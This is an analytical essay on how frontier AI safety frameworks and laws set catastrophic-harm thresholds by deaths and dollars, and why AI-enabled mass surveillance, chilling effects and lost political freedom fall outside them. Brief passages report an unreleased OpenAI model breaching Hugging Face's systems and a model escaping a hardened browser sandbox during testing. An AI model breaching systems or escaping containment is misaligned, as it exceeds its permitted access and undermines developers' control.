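# Defining catastrophic severity for surveillance harms without casualty counts

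## How AI safety rules define a catastrophe

Companies that build the most capable AI models, and some governments, have written rules about the worst harms those models could help cause. Most of these rules set the threshold for a catastrophe as a number of people killed or injured, or a sum of money lost.

Counting deaths and damage is a poor way to measure the harm of mass surveillance. A government that uses AI to read its citizens' messages and obstruct its opponents may take away much of a country's political freedom without killing anyone or destroying anything. People stop writing what they think, opposition parties can no longer plan in private, and the rulers become harder to remove. These losses may last for decades. Whether they can ever be as severe as a catastrophe defined by deaths and damage, and how anyone could tell, depends first on how existing rules measure severity.

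### From a severity level to a capability threshold

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. These frameworks grew out of a proposal for "responsible scaling policies" from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that recur across companies, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, internal and external oversight, and a procedure for updating the policy.

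All of these rules use two quantities, severity and likelihood. Severity is how bad an outcome would be if it happened, and a severity level is a grade for it. Likelihood is the chance that it happens. A pathogen that would kill 10,000 people is equally severe whether the chance of its release is one in ten or one in a million, though that chance greatly affects how much should be spent on preventing it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, commits it to estimating both quantities for several kinds of risk and weighing both before accepting any remaining risk. Separating the two is especially useful for political harms, because people who disagree about how likely AI-enabled repression is in a given country can still agree on how bad it would be.

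Developers cannot measure either quantity directly, because they can only test what a model is able to do. They therefore work backwards from an outcome severe enough to matter. They write down the steps by which somebody could bring it about (a threat model), find the step that currently stops people, and set the capability threshold at the ability a model would need to remove that obstacle. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add stronger safeguards before releasing it or, at the highest thresholds, before training it any further. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* follows this order explicitly, starting from a list of catastrophic outcomes because Meta expects the outcomes to stay the same while model abilities change.

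A deliberate epidemic, for example, could kill thousands of people, and a lack of expertise holds back many would-be attackers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) therefore sets a "High" threshold for models that give a person with only basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases such a model. The "Critical" threshold is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or that could engineer a biological threat from start to finish without human involvement. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI must halt development until it has worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

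In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. During testing, it built an attack that broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer behind it. On a benchmark of exploits for disclosed flaws, it also found and used two undisclosed flaws. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections, then judged them sufficient.

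OpenAI acted on what Astra could do, although the model had not cost anyone a hundred billion dollars. The severity bar had mattered earlier, when the company decided to test for cyberattacks at all. An outcome that doesn't meet the bar gets no threat model, and therefore no test or threshold.

### How high the bars stand

In a footnote, OpenAI defines "severe harm" as an outcome that kills or gravely injures people in the "thousands", or that costs the economy "hundreds of billions" of dollars. The company says it set this threshold high so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. That is a fair reason for a high threshold, but it doesn't justify measuring severity only in casualties and dollars.

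OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm appears still to be in force in December 2026, although the company spent much of the year changing its safety rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August, after an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the revision aims to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, covers structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier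 AI risk*, from November, covers sandboxing, monitoring and safeguards from research through to release. These changes concern how to contain a model, not how much harm counts as severe. When OpenAI assessed Astra in September, it applied the Critical conditions as worded in April 2025.

California law sets a much lower bar. Under SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

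In its legal framework, OpenAI restates the part of this test about harm to people as more than 50 "fatalities", which leaves out the injured. The company acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, and they do. If "thousands" in the other framework means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, its thresholds are 40 times higher for lives and 200 times higher for money. The two frameworks therefore imply different dollar values for a death.

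Other developers rely more on description than on figures. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of devastation, provided that a model directly caused it and that it would not have happened otherwise. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its thresholds where a model would add expected harm "at severe scale", without giving a figure. Meta calls an outcome catastrophic if it would have "large scale, devastating, and potentially irreversible harmful effects", also without a figure.

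Definitions that use words instead of numbers can more easily include political harm. A country that permanently loses its freedom has arguably suffered something large, devastating and irreversible. But Meta applies its definition within three areas: chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, and loss of control over AI systems. The cyber outcomes on its list involve "large-scale casualties or significant financial loss". Google DeepMind goes somewhat further, with a threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, but that threshold concerns influence and has little to do with surveillance.

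### OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a capability

An area of capability must meet all five of the following criteria, including severity, before OpenAI commits to measuring it and preparing safeguards.

1. Plausible: someone can trace a causal path by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or borrow tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
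3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm as the footnote defines it.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, with that actor or at that cost, using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm is inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

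In this wording, "measurable" refers to the model's abilities, so a developer could meet the requirement without being able to measure the harm itself. "Instantaneous or irremediable" requires only one of the two, so a slow harm can still qualify if nothing can undo it. Whether surveillance could meet the criteria depends largely on whether its harm is irremediable.

OpenAI credits Meta's earlier framework with informing its list of five criteria. Meta has four, and it treats measurability as part of plausibility by asking for threat scenarios that it can simulate. Meta is also more open about what the criteria exclude. It concedes that some catastrophic harms may unfold gradually or be partly remediable, and it leaves those to safety processes outside the framework.

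Three areas currently meet OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Five more are in a lower tier called "Research Categories", which OpenAI studies because they could contribute to severe harm, though they do not yet meet the criteria. These include nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to deliberately underperform in tests. Neither list includes surveillance or political repression. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, did track one capability with an obvious political use, persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that, in its April 2025 revision, the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

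### Fundamental rights without a number

The EU AI Act of 2024 covers a wider range of harms. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk". It defines that risk partly by actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, where those effects can spread at scale. Fundamental rights in EU law include respect for private communications, freedom of expression and freedom of assembly. A system that reads everyone's messages would affect all three.

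The EU AI Act requires a "significant impact" but doesn't quantify how much damage to a right qualifies. Its definition of a serious incident has the same gap. The definition lists breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights alongside deaths and serious damage to property, but it doesn't grade those breaches by severity, so unlawfully excluding one person from a service and silencing a whole opposition fall into the same category.

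The European Commission published the Code of Practice in 2025 to help developers comply with the EU AI Act. The Code asks developers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks, but it names only four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's compliance framework uses the same four headings. Under harmful manipulation, it includes campaigns that "undermine democratic processes", which is the closest it comes to a political harm.

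OpenAI describes three tiers of rising capability, with examples, for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits many of these risks better than testing beforehand. Monitoring may well suit influence campaigns better, because they leave traces on a developer's platform. It would help less with a government running a model on its own computers, where the developer may see nothing. Surveillance also differs from manipulation, since a state can read messages without trying to change anyone's mind. European law names the rights at stake, but neither the law nor OpenAI's reading of it provides a way to grade how badly a society has lost them.

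### Three test cases

Three invented cases make the gap easier to see. All their numbers are illustrative.

In the first hypothetical case, someone releases a pathogen that kills 10,000 people. In the second, a cyberattack destroys $100 billion of property and kills no one. In the third, an elected government in a country of 50 million people uses AI to read every private message. Officials learn of every planned protest, new alliance and approach to a possible defector before it has any effect, so the opposition can no longer organise. Nobody dies, and elections continue on schedule. The programme also costs the economy $500 million a year, because firms pay for separate secure systems and foreign customers abandon the country's online services.

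| | Pathogen | Cyberattack | Message-reading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths (illustrative) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Money lost (illustrative) | not specified | $100 billion | $500 million a year |
| OpenAI's "severe harm" | Yes, on deaths | Just short, read literally | No |
| Size of harm under SB 53 | 200 times the bar | 100 times the bar | Below the bar |
| Heading in the EU AI Act | Public health, no number | Public security, no number | Fundamental rights, no number |

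The cyberattack's $100 billion in damage is a hundred times California's threshold, but it falls short of OpenAI's if "hundreds of billions" is read literally. Hardly anyone at OpenAI would dismiss such a loss. This borderline result comes from where the threshold is set, and lowering it would fix the problem.

Changing the thresholds would not make the message-reading case qualify as a catastrophe. It involves no deaths, and at the illustrative $500 million a year, its economic losses would take 400 years to reach $200 billion. They would pass California's $1 billion threshold after two years, but SB 53's threshold applies to losses from a single incident, and this harm is continuous. The statute also lists the kinds of conduct it covers, and officials who deliberately run a surveillance system under their own supervision are doing none of them. Money is also a poor measure of this harm.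 If the government found a way to read the messages without scaring off any customers, the economic loss would fall to zero, but the opposition would be no freer.

The message-reading case affects by far the most people of the three, with 5,000 times as many living under surveillance as the pathogen kills. The numerical definitions don't reflect this number because they count only people who are killed or gravely hurt.

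Developers do not require casualty counts for every risk, however. Meta defines its loss-of-control outcomes as losing the ability to evaluate an AI system before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. It chose these outcomes because many paths to disaster involve them and because it thought listing every later harm was unrealistic. OpenAI likewise tracks AI self-improvement because of how rapid progress might affect human oversight, without specifying a death toll. A similar argument could apply to the message-reading case, since opposition parties and private conversation help a population control its government. The analogy is limited because Meta assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if people lost control of an AI system. For a country that has lost its opposition, an analyst would need either evidence that comparable harm follows or a reason to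 count the lost freedom as a severe harm in itself.

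## What surveillance takes away when nobody is killed

Anyone who wants to count lost freedom as a severe harm in itself has to say what people have lost. Existing catalogues of AI harm do this only in part. The AI Harm Framework from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists violations of privacy, civil rights and democratic norms among its categories, but leaves severity to future versions.

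In the message-reading case, four things could be the harm: the intrusion into private messages, the things people stop saying and doing, the punishment of people identified through their messages, and the unchecked power that officials gain over everyone. These usually occur together and are easy to treat as one harm, but each can occur without the others, so the same case can rank as most severe on one scale and least severe on another.

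### Four candidates for the harm

If the harm is intrusion, severity is measured by the number of people whose messages the state reads. The message-reading case scores 50 million on its first day and stays there whatever the government does with the messages. This is awkward because an email provider's spam filter also processes everybody's messages. Counting only messages read by humans would exclude the spam filter, but then a system in which AI does all the reading and gives officials a short list of names would score almost nothing.

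When people give up lawful speech, searching, association or protest because someone may be watching, the loss is usually called a chilling effect. A severity score based on this effect depends on what the public knows. If the government keeps its surveillance programme secret, people write as freely as before and the score is zero, even if officials are using the programme to wreck every opposition plan. The score would jump when a newspaper exposed the programme, even though the harm to the opposition had begun earlier.

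Evidence from China suggests that surveillance can deter people even when it feels less intrusive. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu 2020) reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two universities. Both kinds of surveillance discouraged civic participation because people feared that the state would single them out. Digital surveillance did less damage to people's trust in each other and to the regime's legitimacy, which Xu attributes to the absence of a human agent intruding on private life.

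Punishment is easier to count, because an analyst can list arrests, dismissals and travel bans. The message-reading case as described includes none of these, so it ranks at the bottom of the scale when severity is measured by punishment. When severity is measured by unchecked power, the case ranks at the top as soon as the system works, before anyone has read a message, because the officials who run it supervise themselves and could act against any of 50 million people.

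| Candidate harm | What an analyst counts | Message-reading case |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | People whose messages the state reads | 50 million |
| Behaviour given up | Speech, meetings and protests that people abandon | High if the public knows, near zero if it does not |
| Punishment | Arrests, dismissals, travel bans | Zero as described |
| Unchecked power | People whom officials could act against at will | 50 million, even before any reading |

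### Power that nobody uses

Unchecked power is the most disputed of the four, because it would count as a harm even if officials never acted on what they learned. The argument for counting it comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy unrelated to the American party. Philip Pettit, one of its most influential modern defenders, holds that people are free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere with their choices. Republicans call this freedom as non-domination and contrast it with the view, which they attribute to liberals, that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them or threatens to.

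The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a standard example in which a master may whip his slaves whenever he likes but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom is just the absence of interference, these slaves have a good deal of it, which some people find deeply counterintuitive.

Roberts (2015), in *A republican account of the value of privacy*, applied this idea to surveillance. Liberals can easily explain why it is harmful to use people's secrets against them, and why it hurts people to know that others have seen their browsing history, since they then start to act for an audience. Liberals have more trouble explaining the harm when a watcher does nothing and nobody discovers them. *Privacy in the Republic* (Roberts, 2019) answers that such a watcher has gained a power to interfere that the watched person does not control, and that this alone makes that person less free.

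Pettit also describes a form of control he calls invigilation, in which someone lets others choose as they please but stands ready to step in if they choose wrongly. The message-reading case fits this description well, since officials leave most conversations alone and act when a plan might work. In an interview on a University of Oxford politics blog, the historian Quentin Skinner applied the republican argument to email, arguing that the power to read people's messages takes away their liberty whatever the state promises about using it. He treated self-censorship as a further loss, which begins once people know about the surveillance.

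The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that unused power matters because of the chance that someone will use it. As Goldwater recounts, they concede that interference with the slave then depends on probability and contingent fact, and Pettit thinks this cannot explain why the slave is unfree.

One objection to scoring an unused surveillance power as a harm in itself is that it seems to belong under likelihood, which safety frameworks keep separate from severity. Suppose a government able to read all messages has a one in ten chance each year of jailing 10,000 opponents (the numbers are illustrative). The severity is 10,000 prisoners, the likelihood is 10% a year, and the expected harm is 1,000 prisoners a year. On this view, an analyst who adds a separate harm for the power to jail them counts the same prisoners twice.

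David Archard, another philosopher, goes further and argues that anyone who cannot act merely because others know their secrets has a weak personality. Roberts answers with evidence that ordinary people care a great deal about privacy. In 1972, for example, a British government committee found that survey respondents ranked it first among seven social or civil rights issues. This is a decent answer to Archard, but it doesn't settle whether people have been harmed by a power they never learn about.

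The argument that unused power should count towards likelihood rather than severity is strongest when a government has built a reading system but left it switched off. Such power does seem better counted under likelihood, partly because people who disagree about the nature of freedom can still discuss a probability. In the message-reading case, however, officials use what they know every day and the opposition has already lost its ability to organise, so there is a harm even without Pettit's republican argument. That argument is still a good reason to distrust low estimates, because the chance of abuse depends on who holds office and can change overnight while the power remains.

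### Why courts struggle with privacy harms

American federal courts face a similar problem, because a plaintiff must show a concrete injury before a court will hear the case. In *Privacy Harms*, the legal scholars Citron and Solove (2022) describe the resulting rulings as inconsistent and badly matched to how privacy violations hurt people.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and activists challenged surveillance by the US National Security Agency. They had spent time and money travelling to meet people in person because they feared that the agency would intercept their calls and emails. Because the programme was secret, they could not prove that the agency was watching them or was certain to do so soon, and the Supreme Court held that they could not sue without such proof.

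*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had wrongly flagged people as potential terrorists. The Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue because the agency had sent their reports to businesses. It turned away another 6,332 with the same false flag on file because no business had yet seen it. In effect, the Court treated unused damaging information as a risk rather than a harm.

Citron and Solove argue that courts struggle to recognize privacy harms because they look for a large, immediate injury to an individual. The loss to each person is often small, much of it is in the future and uncertain, and some of it falls on society as a whole. A severity scale can account for small losses by adding them up. The US Federal Trade Commission already accepts that an injury may be substantial if it does "a small harm to a large number of people".

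Adding up individual intrusions is less useful for measuring the loss to society. A baker who never writes about politics loses little when officials read the bakery's orders. But the baker also lives in a country where no opposition party can organise, and the total would leave that out.

Court rulings are weak evidence of how severe a harm is, because rules on standing decide who may sue. Citron and Solove argue that courts should require proof of harm only when the purpose of a lawsuit is to compensate someone, and a severity scale is not used for compensation.

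### How deaths can fall as control rises

Counts of prisoners and deaths can fall because repression is working, so they are a concrete but unreliable measure of severity.

A government whose police kill 200 protesters a year could begin reading everyone's messages and stop each protest while people are still planning it. The killings would end because there would be no protests, and a severity scale based on deaths would show an improvement of 200 lives a year. A fair assessment would credit those saved lives, but the same programme would also have ended public protest, and a death count leaves out that loss.

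Records of protest and repression are hard to interpret for the same reason. *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (Ritter and Conrad, 2016) starts from the fact that governments and dissidents act on what they expect from each other. People who expect a harsh response may stay at home, so the absence of both protest and crackdown can mean that people are afraid or that they are content. Governments also act early, through curfews, surveillance, infiltration and the arrest of leaders, and the record then shows repression without the protest it prevented.

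To test their account, Ritter and Conrad needed something that changed the amount of protest without directly changing the government's response. They used rain, which keeps people off the streets but, they argue, does not affect orders to repress. They combined daily rainfall with records of protest and repression in African provinces from 1990 to 2012 and in US states from 1974 to 1995. More dissent led to more repression where governments were unlikely to repress in advance, but had no significant effect on it where they were likely to do so.

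They argue that people who protest despite preventive repression have shown they are hard to frighten, so some governments repress them more harshly and others make concessions. The method assumes that rain affects repression only through protest, which is debatable because rain could also affect the police directly. It also doesn't measure how many protests never happened, but it gives a reason to distrust any measure of repression that relies on visible clashes.

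Surveys may not reveal what people under surveillance think. The economist Timur Kuran argued in 1991 that people who fear repression hide their opposition, which Kuran called preference falsification. They hide it from each other as well as from the state, so many people can oppose a government while each believes that few others do. High approval in a survey may therefore reflect loyalty or fear, and an analyst cannot tell which from the survey.

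In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, Xu (2020) argues that a dictator who cannot identify the most determined opponents has to buy off the whole population with welfare and public services. Digital surveillance lets the dictator find those opponents, stop them early and spend less on everyone else. Xu concludes that early prevention reduces the need for later and often more violent repression. This is the clearest statement of how killing could fall as control rises, but it is an inference from the theory, because Xu measured arrests and spending, not killings.

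### When surveillance guides the violence

Xu also found that monitoring does not simply replace punishment. China's Golden Shield Project provided local police with population databases, identity tracking and internet monitoring, and later added networks of street cameras. Because the authorities introduced the project in stages, Xu could compare changes in counties with and without a completed system.

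In counties that piloted the cameras, police detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than they otherwise would have. The average county detained 0.13 a year, so the number nearly doubled. Counties that finished the earlier phase spent roughly 4% to 12% more on public security, depending on the estimation method, and their welfare spending grew more slowly than elsewhere.

The average Chinese county has about 500,000 residents, so the country in the message-reading case has as many people as 100 average counties. At Xu's rate, surveillance would add about ten recorded political prisoners a year. The true figure could be much higher, because the prisoner database misses cases and because reading messages reveals more than watching streets. Still, ten prisoners would count for very little on a scale that starts at thousands of deaths.

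By 2017, detentions in the pilot counties had fallen back to about the same level as elsewhere. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. If the first explanation is right, a scale based on punishment would show the drop in detentions as an improvement.

*Repression Technology* (Gohdes, 2020) separates targeted from untargeted killings in Syria's civil war and compares them with the government's control of internet access. It argues that when the government leaves the internet on, monitoring online communication helps its forces find particular people. When the government cuts access, it loses that information and its violence becomes less targeted. In an earlier talk, Gohdes (2014) reported that in governorates with full internet access, one in four killings was targeted, compared with fewer than one in ten in governorates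 with none.

These figures are shares, so they don't show that monitoring raises the total number of deaths. Suppose 90 of 1,000 killings are targeted in a province without internet, and 90 of 360 in a connected one. The connected province has far fewer deaths, but the state singled out the same number of people in both. The government may also cut access in places it is about to attack, where killing would be less targeted for other reasons. Evidence from a civil war also may not apply to a country that holds regular elections.

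Dragu and Lupu (2023) give some theoretical support to the more pessimistic reading in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*. They used a game-theoretic model, a mathematical account of how a regime and its opponents respond to each other, to study technology that helps both sides. They conclude that such technology may strengthen authoritarian control by making a wide range of human rights abuses easier. A death toll could therefore rise or fall as surveillance spreads, so even an accurate toll is a poor substitute for a measure of lost freedom.

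### Counting each loss once

The candidate harms often cause one another. Reading messages gives officials power, fear of that power silences people, and officials punish some of those who keep talking. A teacher might abandon a plan to found a political party because officials may be reading her messages. A scale that adds all the candidate harms together would count her three times, as someone whose messages the state reads, someone in its power and someone it has deterred. Since most of what she has lost is the party, a scale should grade that loss and treat the intrusion, and the power it gives officials, as evidence of how likely such losses are and how many people they could affect.

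A severity assessment can count losses separately even when they share a cause. If the police jail a teacher and a thousand of her colleagues stop going to meetings, her imprisonment and their withdrawal are different losses to different people, and both count. It is harder to decide what to count when one loss leads to another. If rulers stay in office longer because nobody can organise against them, an analyst who grades both the withdrawal and the longer rule has to explain what further harm the longer rule does.

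A scale also has to separate the harm from ordinary law enforcement. Police who read 2,000 suspects' messages under court warrants intrude on all of them, but a judge can refuse the warrants and a legislature can change the law. On the republican view, this control makes a large difference. Roberts argues that interference with privacy carries out citizens' collective will if they made the rules for it together and each had a real chance to influence them. Skinner argues more concretely that people must know in advance what the state monitors, why, and what penalties they could face, and that the monitoring agencies must answer to parliament as well as to the executive.

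Such safeguards may not be enough. Hoye and Monaghan (2015), in *Surveillance, freedom and the republic*, argue that surveillance power has outgrown the institutions that republicans traditionally relied on to restrain the state. The message-reading case shows one way this could happen. The country still holds elections, but voters can use them against the programme only if someone can organise a campaign, and officials learn of every campaign in advance. An analyst should therefore ask whether a court or legislature that the government does not control can inspect the system and shut it down.

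Good oversight reduces unchecked power, but it doesn't guarantee that people will speak freely. Some will stop writing certain things because they know the police could lawfully read them. A severity scale should count that lost speech even when every warrant is valid.

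## Measuring how far surveillance deters dissent

To count lost speech, an analyst has to estimate how many people would have spoken, searched, met or marched if nobody had been watching. The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers:

deterred participation = people exposed × share who would have acted × proportional fall × years the fall lasts

The message-reading case exposes 50 million people. If 4% of them would normally take part in some political action each year, that is 2 million participants. If surveillance deters 25% of those participants, 500,000 fewer people take part each year. Over ten years, that adds up to 5 million lost participant-years, each representing one person who would have taken part in a given year but didn't. The 4% and the 25% are illustrative, like the other figures in the case.

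Exposure is the easiest of the four inputs to establish. Surveys taken before the programme began can supply the share who would have acted, though that share depends heavily on what counts as political action, since far more people sign petitions than join marches. The proportional fall is harder to establish, and published estimates range from zero to about 25%. Duration varies most. A 25% fall that fades after three months removes 125,000 participant-years, while one that lasts ten years removes 5 million.

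The calculation covers only people who hold back out of fear. If officials read about a march and ban it, the people who still wanted to march are also harmed, but the ban stopped them, not fear, so an analyst should count them separately.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing classified documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents described PRISM, a programme for obtaining data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and other companies. The surveillance was already years old, but many more people learned about it that month, so researchers could compare behaviour before and after.

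In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) counted views of 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The subjects came from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. The articles drew more than 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014. Average monthly views fell from 2.78 million before the leaks to 2.25 million afterwards.

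Article views might have been falling anyway, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. The gap was just under 25% of views, excluding the article on Hamas, whose readership had jumped during two wars in Gaza. But English Wikipedia as a whole lost about 15% of its views in the same month, so only about 10 percentage points of the fall look specific to the sensitive articles.

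Penney also compared 30 of the more sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. Views of the sensitive articles fell by 26% and views of the security articles by 19%. Correcting for the correlation between consecutive months' views changed these falls to 25% and 7%. Neither fall in the security articles was statistically significant. The extra fall in the sensitive articles was 7 or 18 percentage points, depending on whether the correction is applied, which is a wide range to use in the formula.

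Penney suggests that the effect may have been long-lasting, even permanent, because views had been rising before June 2013 and then declined until the data ended 14 months later. This reversal appears only if the Hamas article is left out; with it included, views dropped in June 2013 and then kept rising. That article drew 1.2 million views in July 2014, about 17 times its usual number, so a year after the leaks many readers' interest in a war outweighed any remaining fear.

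Search data show a similar pattern. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) tracked 282 search terms during 2013 in the United States and ten of its main trading partners. Nearly 6,000 online workers rated the terms, including by how likely each was to get somebody into trouble with the US government. Searches for terms rated highly likely to do so fell by roughly 10% after the leaks. The study used Google Trends, which reports an index from 0 to 100 instead of the number of searches, so it can give a proportional fall but not a count of people.

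Lumley (2014), in *Who's afraid of the NSA?*, questioned an earlier version of this study because merely embarrassing searches had fallen by a similar amount. Either people were also worried about the NSA seeing their searches for porn, or something else explained both falls. The 2015 version partly answers this. In the United States, the fall was mostly confined to terms that might cause trouble with the government, and the fall in embarrassing searches came mainly from other countries. The effect may also have been brief, as Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to their normal pace within a few months.

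Neither study measured dissent. Most people who read about dirty bombs are not engaged in politics, and they lose little by stopping. Still, a fall of around a tenth is notable in a country where there was no sign that anyone had been punished for reading encyclopedia articles.

### What people will say when reminded that someone is watching

Posting an opinion is closer to dissent than reading an article. In 2016 the communications researcher Elizabeth Stoycheff published an experiment in which 255 participants saw an invented Facebook post about US airstrikes against Islamic State in Iraq. According to Elektor's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, most participants supported or tolerated government surveillance. With the government watching, these people spoke up more when they thought most others agreed with them, and less when they thought they were in the minority.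 Public approval of a surveillance programme is therefore poor evidence that it doesn't stop people from speaking up.

This result also shows why an analyst has to count critical speech separately from other speech. If ten supporters of the government start posting and ten critics stop, the total number of posts stays the same and the formula gives a loss of zero.

In a larger experiment, Karpa (2026), *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, surveyed 5,025 people in authoritarian Kazakhstan in November 2023. Some first read a reminder that the government could access their online activity, some read an assurance that encryption protected their answers, and the rest read neither. All were then asked three sensitive questions, about protest, sanctions on Russia and the invasion of Ukraine, and a harmless one about long working hours. The reminder raised the share who preferred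 not to answer the sensitive questions by an average of 3.3 percentage points. It had no effect on the harmless question, and the assurance had no measurable effect on the sensitive ones.

The protest question accounted for most of the change. Without a reminder, 71.4% of people answered it and the rest declined. The reminder lowered the share who answered by about four percentage points, a relative fall of 5.5%.

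Among people who followed foreign media, the reminder raised refusals by 6.1 points, compared with 0.9 among everyone else. Karpa favors the explanation that better-informed people know which subjects are dangerous. But people who used only domestic media refused more often to begin with, so they may have had less left to withhold. If so, the measured effect of surveillance could be smallest where surveillance has already silenced the most people.

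In Switzerland, a democracy, Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 internet users 19 prompts over six weeks for their 2026 paper, *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, and a random draw decided whether they mentioned the automated collection of personal data. For example, an article on new abortion bans had a surveillance version about women deleting period-tracking apps. When people read the surveillance version, their comfort with sharing an opinion fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and their odds of feeling comfortable giving personal details fell by 23%.

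Participants who saw more of the surveillance versions over the six weeks were not reliably less comfortable than those who saw fewer. This was a weak test because, by chance, nearly everyone saw a similar number. The treatment was also mild. Participants already felt watched, and the articles raised their average score for that feeling only from 3.69 to 3.77 out of 5.

Several studies found little or no deterrence. Festic and colleagues list a study of more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages, which found almost no sign of self-censorship after a law against online hate speech took effect. Teaching 500 Austrian students about data collection had no significant effect on their behaviour. In Hong Kong, a survey of 504 people before and after the national security law found no direct effect on expression. Opponents of the government feared the law more, and this fear led them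 to guard their privacy and become more politically active rather than fall silent. However, the German and Hong Kong studies tested new laws rather than new surveillance, and frightened people may not answer a political survey honestly.

None of these experiments tested AI that reads private messages. The Swiss experiment comes closest because it concerned automated monitoring, but its participants had no reason to think an official would act on what they wrote. Using the measured declines to estimate the effect of AI that reads private messages is therefore crude, though it gives a sense of scale.

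| Source of the estimate | What fell | Proportional fall | Participants lost each year in the message-reading case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpa | Answers to a question about protest | 5.5% | 110,000 |
| Penney | Views of sensitive articles, beyond Wikipedia's general fall | About 10% | 200,000 |
| Marthews and Tucker | Searches that might cause trouble with the government | About 10% | 200,000 |
| Illustrative assumption | Political participation | 25% | 500,000 |

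The assumed 25% is well above anything these studies support once general trends are taken out. It could still be too low for the message-reading case, because officials using what they read every day gives people a much stronger reason to keep quiet than a sentence in a survey or a story in a newspaper.

### Activists who stop trusting each other

People who have lived under close surveillance describe larger changes. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. The interviewees, who included opposition politicians, journalists and human rights activists, had all experienced state surveillance or strongly suspected it. Most reported that fear of surveillance led people to censor themselves, avoid anyone the state might be watching and lose trust in colleagues.

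The loss of trust did the most damage to organising. One Zimbabwean activist stopped planning big demonstrations and held small ones among trusted friends, because any newcomer might be an informer. Another would mobilise only through a "chain of trust", which limits a movement to people who already know each other. A Ugandan interviewee said activists could not organise by phone because people assumed the state was listening.

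Some people found ways to speak despite their fear. A Zimbabwean with a well-known Twitter account said that about a third of its posts came from other people, who were afraid to publish the material themselves. A Ugandan critic kept appearing on television but began to speak "in parables". A count of silenced people would include the Zimbabwean's contributors, even though their words still reached the public. It would leave out the Ugandan critic, whose words had lost much of their force.

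The interviews cannot show what proportion of dissent surveillance deterred, because the researchers chose people whom the state had probably watched and did not interview a comparable group that it had left alone. Informers and physical surveillance caused much of the fear, and an AI system that reads messages might not make friends as suspicious of each other.

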